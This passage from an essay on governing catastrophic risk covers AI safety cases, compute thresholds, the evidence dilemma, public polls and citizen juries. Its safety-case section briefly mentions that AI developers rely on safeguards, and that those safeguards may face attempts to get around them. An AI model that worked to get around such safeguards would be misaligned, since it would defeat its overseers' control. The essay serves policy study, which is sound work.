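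Comparison with rivals can also let the risk rise gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies measure this "marginal risk" against various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. If each release adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, and everyone regards 10 per cent as minor, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases. European transport regulators also rely on comparison, but they prevent this gradual rise by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

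A company that wants to take its rivals into account could report its model's total risk and marginal risk separately. Readers could then see whether the company regards the model as safe or merely as no worse than the alternatives. They would also need a way to check the company's claims about its rivals, since a company can easily convince itself that its rivals are close behind.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

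A government or a company's own board could require developers to show that a system is safe enough, instead of waiting for a test to show danger. Developers in several other industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Safety cases for AI typically rely on one of three claims: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for some specific risks. Some researchers want broader safety cases that would show that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of deployment is below an acceptable level.

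The biology trial suggests how hard it could be to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. After eight weeks with 153 people, Hong and colleagues still could not rule out a doubling of success in the core sequence. A developer would need a far larger trial to rule it out, and would have to repeat that trial for the next model. Developers will therefore probably rely more on safeguards, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, and the question will become how well those safeguards resist attempts to get around them.

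Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technologies whose ways of failing they understood. A safety case can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, so for AI it might create false confidence about the failures that matter most. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments also applies, especially if the developer claims the risk is tiny.

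This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a safety case is still worth requiring. A developer who has to write down an argument also has to write down its assumptions, which other people can then challenge. Dropping the requirement would make those assumptions harder to find without revealing any of the unknown dangers.

A requirement to show safety achieves little, though, if nobody has said how much safety is enough. In the survey, experts tended to agree (0.83) that companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they can't put adequate safeguards in place. They agreed more strongly (1.13) that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate. Under such a rule, whether a safety case passed would depend almost entirely on the reviewer's attitude to the company. Whoever imposes the burden of proof also has to set the standard of proof, which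 requires judging how bad it would be to approve an unsafe model or to stop a safe one.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI systems may develop a dangerous ability before governments have any protection against it.

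The history of compute thresholds supports the people who want evidence first. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, so policymakers used it to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set it at 10²⁶. Critics complained that neither the EU nor the US had justified its figure with evidence. Respondents to the survey's accompanying public consultation added that developers were learning to get more ability from less computing, so a fixed number would soon be out of date. Regulators waste time on harmless models if the threshold is too low and miss dangerous ones if it is too high. A rule may also be hard to change once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

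In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, though they accept that evidence is indispensable. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which helped to delay regulation. They conclude that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for them.

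The tobacco comparison is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it can't establish that a particular risk from AI is real. By the mid-1960s, researchers had many studies linking smoking to cancer, and the industry was denying that evidence. By contrast, people who say the evidence on AI and biological weapons is thin are right, as the trial shows.

Their proposal to regulate for evidence is much stronger, because AI companies hold most of the relevant information. If a government must prove that models are dangerous before it can require companies to disclose their test results, it may never get the evidence it needs. Disclosure is also far less burdensome than a ban, so a much lower probability of harm is enough to justify it. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, likewise hold that policy should help to generate evidence as well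 as respond to it. The two papers address different concerns but make some of the same recommendations.

They leave open what a government should do while it waits for evidence, and for AI it may be waiting most of the time. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A government that acted only on completed trials would always be relying on evidence about models that people had partly stopped using. This delay weakens a null result more than a positive one. If the trial had found that AI helped beginners a great deal, that would probably have held for later and more capable models. But it found no significant effect, which is little evidence of what those models can do. A government that waits for evidence is therefore more likely to miss a new danger than to exaggerate an old one.

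Governments could reduce the harm from acting too early by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless new evidence supports it. This would partly answer the objection that bad rules are hard to remove. But a company that expected a restriction to lapse would have little reason to help anyone study the danger. Lawmakers would have to either pair the expiry date with a duty to disclose test results or keep the restriction until the company produces evidence of safety. If the evidence remained inconclusive, the restriction would lapse under the first arrangement and stay under the second, so lawmakers would still be choosing which side to favour.

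## Who should make the value judgments

If nobody can avoid value judgments in assessing risk, somebody's values will settle them, and philosophers disagree about whose values should. Lawmakers who put an expiry date on a restriction decide which side wins if the evidence stays inconclusive. Voters can remove lawmakers who choose badly, but they did not elect the pathologists who classified rat livers for Dow Chemical, or Arthur Compton, who apparently picked a limit of three in a million on behalf of everyone alive.

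### The scientist's own values

Douglas thinks the scientists who face these choices should weigh the foreseeable harms themselves and tell readers what they did. She also favours involving the public in some assessments. But she thinks scientists cannot hand over the whole responsibility, because many choices come up at the laboratory bench, where nobody else would notice them.

Disclosing value judgments is of limited help. A pathologist might write that she classified doubtful slides as tumours because she worries more about cancer than about industry's costs. A reader with the opposite priorities then knows that he would have counted fewer tumours, but not how many fewer. He can't correct for her choice unless she also lists the doubtful slides. She may not know what to disclose, if Elliott is right that scientists often can't tell by introspection how a value affected their reasoning.

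*A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) shares the aim behind Douglas's position, that science should make society better, but argues that this aim counts against her answer. To take the consequences of error seriously, scientists have to work out which social decisions their results will affect and what each option would lead to, and they are not well placed to do this. If policymakers then weigh the same consequences again, their decisions may be skewed, as MacGillivray also warned. The article accepts that the argument from inductive risk is stronger in some contexts. One plausible example is a seismologist who must herself decide whether to sound the sirens.

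A scientist assessing an existential risk can easily judge the harm of missing a real threat, because most people can see without special training that extinction would be terrible. But she also has to estimate the harm of a false alarm, which might include delayed medicines, abandoned research or a rival country going ahead anyway. A physicist or virologist has no special knowledge of these. If she also decided questions such as whether to count people who would never be born, she would be choosing for billions of others without knowing any more about such questions than they do.

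### Shared standards and public trust

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt thinks the whole research community should follow the same rules. One such rule is the 5 per cent significance level, which balances false alarms against missed effects and which no researcher chose to suit her own politics. As Cairns explains in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, Wilholt thinks that trust in science depends on researchers widely following such rules, so that people can rely on a result as much as its reliability warrants. If each laboratory set its own level, readers would have to investigate the values of its staff before using its findings.

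Stephen John argues in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015) that the standard for public statements should be high as well as fixed. Scientists who address the public can't adjust a claim for each listener. If they assert only claims that meet a very demanding standard, nearly everyone can accept those claims, whatever they have at stake.

This works well when scientists announce a danger, but it makes their silence hard to interpret. Suppose a national academy announces a hazard only when it is at least 95 per cent sure the hazard is real. A government that would stop an experiment at a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster needs to hear about hazards far less certain than that. If it treats silence as an all-clear, it may tolerate a risk thousands of times higher than its own limit. The academy could demand equally strong evidence before calling anything safe, but then it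 would have nothing to say about most unfamiliar hazards. Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities suits these cases better.

Liam Kofi Bright's *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* (2018) reconstructs the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's case for keeping values out of research. Du Bois argued that a democracy needs scientific findings to make good policy, and that citizens will use the findings only if they trust the scientists. They will stop trusting scientists who seem to be pursuing social reform as well as the truth. Scientists who want reform should therefore aim only at the truth in their research and let others use the results, or they will damage both science and reform.

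This argument doesn't remove the problem, because an assessor who aims only at the truth must still decide what to do with a borderline slide. It does give her a reason to publish the doubtful cases and let other people choose. The argument also depends on a prediction about trust, and people can lose trust in scientists who appear neutral too. Johnson, for example, became more suspicious because CERN avoided discussing acceptable risk. Du Bois himself left his university post in 1910 to campaign for civil rights, and later wrote that he could not remain a detached scientist while mobs were lynching Black people. A scientist who believed that a catastrophe was close might also feel unable to stay detached.

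### The public's values

Andrew Schroeder accepts that values affect research but thinks those values should be the public's. According to Cairns, Schroeder wants scientists who must make a value judgment to use the informed values of policymakers and the public, and to prefer the more common ones when they can't accommodate everybody. An assessor who cares little about future generations would still have to take them into account if most people care about them. Schroeder thinks this need not burden scientists much, because there is already a lot of data about the public's values on some issues.

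Polls on catastrophic risks mostly measure worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. In a poll of 2,100 American adults conducted for Politico that September, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Only 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, so at least 15 per cent of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk but did not support a pause. They may have found the risk tolerable or doubted that a pause would work, and an assessor who wanted to use their values would need to know which.

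People also tend to ask for certainty when they don't have to give anything up for it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. No engineer can guarantee that a switch will never fail, so their answer doesn't show what chance of failure they would accept.

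An Australian survey came closer to asking about acceptable risk. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that experts' assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. It gives the risk of dying on a flight as 1 in 30 million, and the annual death toll as about 150. But "as safe as flying" could mean different limits on the risk of extinction. If it means no more than 150 expected deaths a year, the annual limit is about 1 in 53 million. If it means the risk of taking ten flights a year, the annual limit is 1 in 3 million, almost 18 times higher. Passengers also choose to fly and benefit from it, whereas many of the people killed in an AI catastrophe might have had no choice about AI and no benefit from it.

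Pollsters could ask people directly for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, but the answers might not be very informative. A 2023 survey report, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, warns that people who answer in probabilities may not understand what the figures imply, and that the question's wording and the answer options could strongly affect the results. Economists can instead derive a limit from assumptions about what people want. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on the planner's patience and risk aversion. Surveys can measure both attitudes, but how cautious people are with their savings may not reveal much about how they feel about extinction.

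AI companies don't appear to have asked the public either. When Stelling and colleagues graded Google DeepMind's safety framework, they found no evidence that the company had consulted the public on acceptable levels of risk. The public might also prefer somebody else to decide, so an assessor who follows the public's values may find that it wants her to use her own. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked American adults who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second.

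Cairns emphasises that relying only on the majority's values would be a problem even with perfect data. If 60 per cent of people would discount the lives of future generations and 40 per cent would not, a report that did so would give the minority no figures to argue with, although a minority may need scientific support more than anyone to persuade the rest.

### Values reached by discussion

Several philosophers would rely on values that people reach through discussion. In Philip Kitcher's "well-ordered science", the right choices are those that representatives of different viewpoints would make after ideal deliberation, in which they were fully informed and took one another's needs seriously. This is a standard for judging institutions, but it doesn't tell an assessor what to write in an assessment, since nobody has held the ideal deliberation. Greg Lusk and Zeynep Pamuk want people to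 hold actual discussions. On Cairns's reading, Lusk seems to think that one set of democratically chosen values could guide many scientific decisions, while Pamuk expects each uncertain, high-stakes decision to need its own hearing.

Real discussions are slow, and existing inequalities between participants carry over into them. Cairns considers how the World Health Organization (WHO) could have used its assembly of 194 member states to deliberate about a pandemic. Some scholars of the WHO think that weaker states are reluctant to defy powerful neighbours, creditors and trading partners, and a well-chaired meeting would not change that.

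Cairns discusses the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The WHO's 2003 description of a pandemic referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009, when swine flu was spreading fast but nobody knew how deadly it was, the organisation dropped those words. It declared a pandemic in June, which prompted governments to activate their response plans. The virus turned out to be mild. The Council of Europe later complained that the WHO had removed severity from the criteria, and the WHO replied that it had changed only a description, not a definition. The director-general had the power to declare a pandemic, advised by a 15-person committee that met in private. The WHO's assembly had met that May without discussing what should count as a pandemic.

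Cairns separates two judgments that the officials treated as one. The first was how much evidence of danger justified acting, a matter of inductive risk. The second was what "pandemic" should mean, which involves what Cairns calls ontic risk, the risk of harm from drawing a category's boundary in one place rather than another. The officials reasonably thought overreacting would be better than reacting too late. But they changed the definition to fit the response they wanted, so their values made the claim "swine flu is a pandemic" true.

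Cairns compares this to a jury that rewrites the law of slander because it wants to convict. Legislators define slander, and jurors decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Nobody thinks jurors should consult opinion polls before reaching a verdict. Cairns suggests that the public or its representatives could similarly settle the definitions that scientists use and leave judgments about evidence to experts. Scientists would then have to consult the public far less often, because they apply definitions much more often than they change them.

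The comparison leaves out that the law also sets the standard of proof. Jurors in a criminal trial are instructed to convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, and the public can debate that standard as openly as the definition of a crime. If a legislature defined a catastrophe as the death of 10 per cent of humanity but let experts decide how probable one must be before they issue a warning, the experts would still control much of the policy. Cairns's division works better if the public sets both the definition and the threshold, and leaves experts to judge whether a particular case meets them.

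### A report for readers who disagree

An assessor doesn't need to find the right values if she can show what follows from several. Suppose a government asks a panel about a programme of research on dangerous viruses. The programme will lead to vaccines that save a million lives if all goes well, but a modified virus could escape and kill everyone. The panel's members can defend estimates of that risk from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000, with a weighted average of 1 in 30,000. They could publish the following table, which uses the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) and assumes that the programme doesn't affect other extinction risks.

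| What the reader counts as the loss | Loss (*L*) | Highest acceptable risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deaths of people now alive | 8 billion lives | 1 in 8,000 | Go ahead, whichever estimate is right |
| The deaths of people now alive, with twice the weight because nobody would survive | Equivalent to 16 billion lives | 1 in 16,000 | Go ahead at the average, stop at the highest estimate |
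| The deaths of people now alive, and 8 billion future lives per century for about ten centuries (a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each) | About 88 billion lives | About 1 in 88,000 | Stop at the average, go ahead at the lowest estimate |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 10¹⁶ lives | 1 in 10 billion | Stop, whichever estimate is right |

A minister who finds her own view in the table can see what it commits her to, and her opponents can see which of her values to challenge. The table also shows who should pay for more research. Someone who holds the view in the first or last row has no reason to wait for a better estimate, because no estimate within the panel's range would change her decision. Those who hold the other two views might decide differently if the panel could narrow the range.

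The panel still has to decide which rows to print. No value of *L* represents the view that it is wrong to gamble with everybody's life without their consent, however good the odds, so this table has no row for it. The panel could add a sentence about that view, but only if somebody on the panel had thought of it.

Choices inside the estimate are harder to handle. If the panel had made five doubtful choices with two options each, such as how to classify accidents at other laboratories, a complete report would need 32 versions of every estimate. With ten such choices, it would need 1,024. In practice, the panel would have to find the choices that make the most difference and report only those. Cairns reports that John doubts anyone can easily identify the values in a piece of science, or replace them without losing knowledge. This problem is serious when a result depends on old computer code,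 as in climate modelling, but less serious for a short argument about a collider, because an outsider such as Kent could find the doubtful assumptions by reading the paper.

### Maps of possible policies

The virus table compares only two options, going ahead and stopping. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch wanted assessments to cover many more. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they compare scientific advisers to mapmakers who explore several routes for a traveller without choosing the destination. The procedure has roughly four steps:

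1. Scientists, officials and affected groups agree on the problem and on a range of goals that people actually hold.
2. Scientists work out several policy pathways, including ones that serve rival goals.
3. They describe each pathway's costs, benefits, side effects and uncertainties, and say which value judgments it depends on.
4. The public and its representatives debate the map, and may revise their goals when they see what achieving them would involve.

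The last step distinguishes this procedure from the old division of labour, in which politicians choose the ends and experts find the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who draw on the pragmatist John Dewey, think people can't judge a goal sensibly until they know what reaching it would require. A government might begin by demanding vaccines against every dangerous virus, then settle for fewer once it learned that researchers could develop half the vaccines without making any virus more dangerous.

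An assessment of policy options can mislead by leaving some out. Cremer and Kemp complain that influential writers on existential risk treat stopping a dangerous technology as infeasible and therefore rarely examine it. They cite a 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area, as evidence that governments can halt a technology. One success with a weapon of doubtful value doesn't show that governments could halt a profitable technology, but it is a good reason to include the option in assessments and estimate its chances.

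Experts can also describe policy options in much less detail when a risk is unprecedented. Climate economists can estimate the cost of a carbon tax from existing taxes, but nobody has comparable evidence about how a worldwide ban on some line of research would work, or how people would evade it.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment. A legislature could define the catastrophe, set the highest acceptable probability, say who must produce the evidence, and name the body that would apply these rules. Experts would then assess each project, and the decision would follow from the rules and their assessment unless the legislature voted to change the limit.

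The swine flu case shows why it matters when limits are set. The WHO changed its wording while it was deciding about a particular virus, so critics could suspect that it had chosen the words to get the result it wanted. They could not have made that charge if the assembly had adopted the new wording two years earlier. Setting limits in advance also suits emergencies, because the slow public debate takes place before the emergency begins. It suits secret projects too, because citizens can set a limit on the risk from a bomb without knowing its design.

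Limits are easiest to accept before they restrict anyone, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests. A company can change its own policy at any time, whereas a legislature has to vote in public, which makes abandoning a limit harder but not impossible. A limit can also be wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. If legislators set it for particle physics, where the benefit is knowledge, it could block a vaccine that would save millions of people. They could avoid this by fixing the relative weights of lives saved and lives risked and letting the probability limit vary with the benefit, but then they would have to state those weights publicly.

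### Hearings before a citizen jury

Pamuk proposes to let ordinary people judge disputes between experts directly. In *Judging the Science* (2022), a review in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alexander Stern describes the "science court" from her book *Politics and Expertise*. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a court in the 1960s in which scientists would argue only about facts, with scientists from other fields as judges. President Ford set up a task force to consider it, but the idea faded after he lost office. Pamuk replaces the scientific judges with citizens and asks them about policy as well as facts:

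1. Members of the public petition for a hearing on a specific question, such as which of three climate policies to adopt.
2. The petitioners prepare the case for one side and recruit experts, partly with public money.
3. The court's own staff prepare the opposing case and recruit other experts.
4. A jury of randomly selected citizens hears the experts argue and can question them.
5. The jury makes a recommendation to politicians or a government agency.

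Pamuk says in the Undark podcast *Risky Science and Public Consent* that she hadn't previously combined the court with her argument that citizens should sometimes be able to ban risky science, but sees no reason not to. For experiments that could affect the whole planet, she suggests a national convention of perhaps hundreds of randomly chosen people.

The legal scholar Alta Charo disagrees with Pamuk on this point. Charo thinks the public should say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, then leave the rest to technically trained regulators. She recalls people asking, after her talks about genetically engineered mosquitoes, whether a bite would turn them into mosquitoes. Pamuk replies that if scientists release the mosquitoes anyway, the same people will be frightened and will trust science even less. Both points can be true. Such misunderstandings are a reason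 to explain the science before the jury votes, and to doubt the vote if the explanation was poor.

Kent's dispute with the RHIC committee suggests what an adversary can contribute. Jurors could not have checked the physics of strangelets, but they could easily have understood his objection to calling a bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable. They would have had much more trouble with the committee's reply that theory made the bound irrelevant. A two-sided hearing might also have made a fringe worry look like an even split among experts, because the court must find someone to argue each side.

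Random selection matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that organisers gave the audience at a public event on AI at Harvard. Before the event began, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in a 2023 survey. One cause of the difference, probably among several, is that people who attend such events are often already worried. A hearing that relied on volunteers would start with a similarly worried jury. Even a random jury can't prevent what Stern fears, that the most extreme activists would bring the petitions, or that legislators would ignore the verdict.

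### Experts on the range, citizens on the response

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a different division of work between experts and citizens in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which is about beings that may be able to feel, such as crabs and octopuses. Experts identify the range of views that a reasonable person could hold on the evidence. If that range includes the possibility that crabs feel pain, society has a duty to consider precautions. A panel of randomly selected citizens then judges which precautions are proportionate, but doesn't settle whether crabs feel pain. Birch gives the panel four tests: a precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats comparable risks.

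If Birch's procedure were applied to the virus programme, the experts would report that any estimate from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, and they would not have to agree on one. The citizens would compare responses such as a ban, a remote laboratory or stricter inspections. They would still make the moral decision, but they would not have to judge between virologists as they would in Pamuk's court.

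The experts still have considerable power, because they decide which views are reasonable. Suppose one virologist in the group defends an estimate of 1 in 5,000. If her colleagues count it as reasonable, the range extends past the limit of 1 in 8,000 in the first row of the table, and even somebody who counts only present deaths has a reason to hesitate. If they dismiss it, the citizens may never hear of it. Since missing a real hazard is much worse than spending an afternoon on a false one, the experts should dismiss an estimate only when they can say what is wrong with it, and should then publish it with their reasons. Pamuk's adversarial hearing could be useful for this narrower task, with the virologist defending her estimate against her colleagues.

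Consistency is also harder to judge for extinction than for crabs. A panel can compare the treatment of crabs with that of fish. It might compare a risk to everybody with nuclear deterrence, which governments tolerate, or with the British limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year for nuclear power, and these comparisons would support very different precautions.

### Secrecy, speed and the people who can't vote

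Cremer and Kemp want democracy throughout the study of existential risk. They propose holding assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer, surveying moral views, and recruiting people from more varied backgrounds into the field. They also want deliberative assemblies to examine policy recommendations, which a larger number of ordinary citizens would then have to approve.

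They argue, first, that the future of humanity belongs to everyone, so anyone who excludes a viewpoint needs a compelling argument. Second, they say diverse groups make better judgments, citing a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of more able individuals. Third, they expect citizens to restrain experts, since voters are unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

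Hong and Page's result assumes that the problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better solution. It may therefore be a reason to recruit varied researchers to look for overlooked hazards, but it can't show that a diverse assembly will reach the right answer about how much future lives matter. Cremer and Kemp's evidence for the brake includes findings that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But voters can see a famine coming and punish a government that allows it, and no voters would be left to punish a government that allowed human extinction.

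Secrecy is a problem for every procedure that depends on an informed public. A panel that explained how a virus could escape its controls might help a terrorist. Officials could show the details to a jury with security clearance, but the rest of the public would have to trust the jury. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments abuse this kind of excuse. In the United States, they write, the threat of nuclear war led to unprecedented military secrecy, which weakened democratic control over the military and did little, as far as anyone can show, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The study is a reason not to assume that emergency powers save lives, but it doesn't prove that they cause deaths, because governments that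 use them heavily may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

Some procedures are too slow for an emergency. Scientists identified swine flu in March 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic in June. A petition, two teams of experts and a randomly selected jury would probably have taken longer than that. Only limits agreed in advance work fast enough, and a jury can review afterwards how officials applied them.

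National procedures exclude most of the people at risk. Even a jury that perfectly represented Americans would represent only about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the virus programme would save a million Americans and the jury counted only the roughly 340 million American lives at stake, the jury would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 340. Counting everyone now alive lowers the limit to 1 in 8,000. Jurors might care about foreigners, but a national hearing does not require them to. An international assembly would represent more of the people at risk, though as the WHO shows, it might also reproduce the inequalities between their governments.

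No assembly can include people who haven't been born. A state can appoint somebody to speak for them, as Wales did when it created a commissioner for future generations under a 2015 law. The commissioner can reasonably assume that people in 2150 will want clean water. Extinction is harder, because those people will exist only if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing would wrong them. A government takes a side in that disagreement whether it lets an advocate argue on their behalf or refuses. A jury could hear from both an advocate and somebody who denies that merely possible people have any claims, but living people would still be making the decision.
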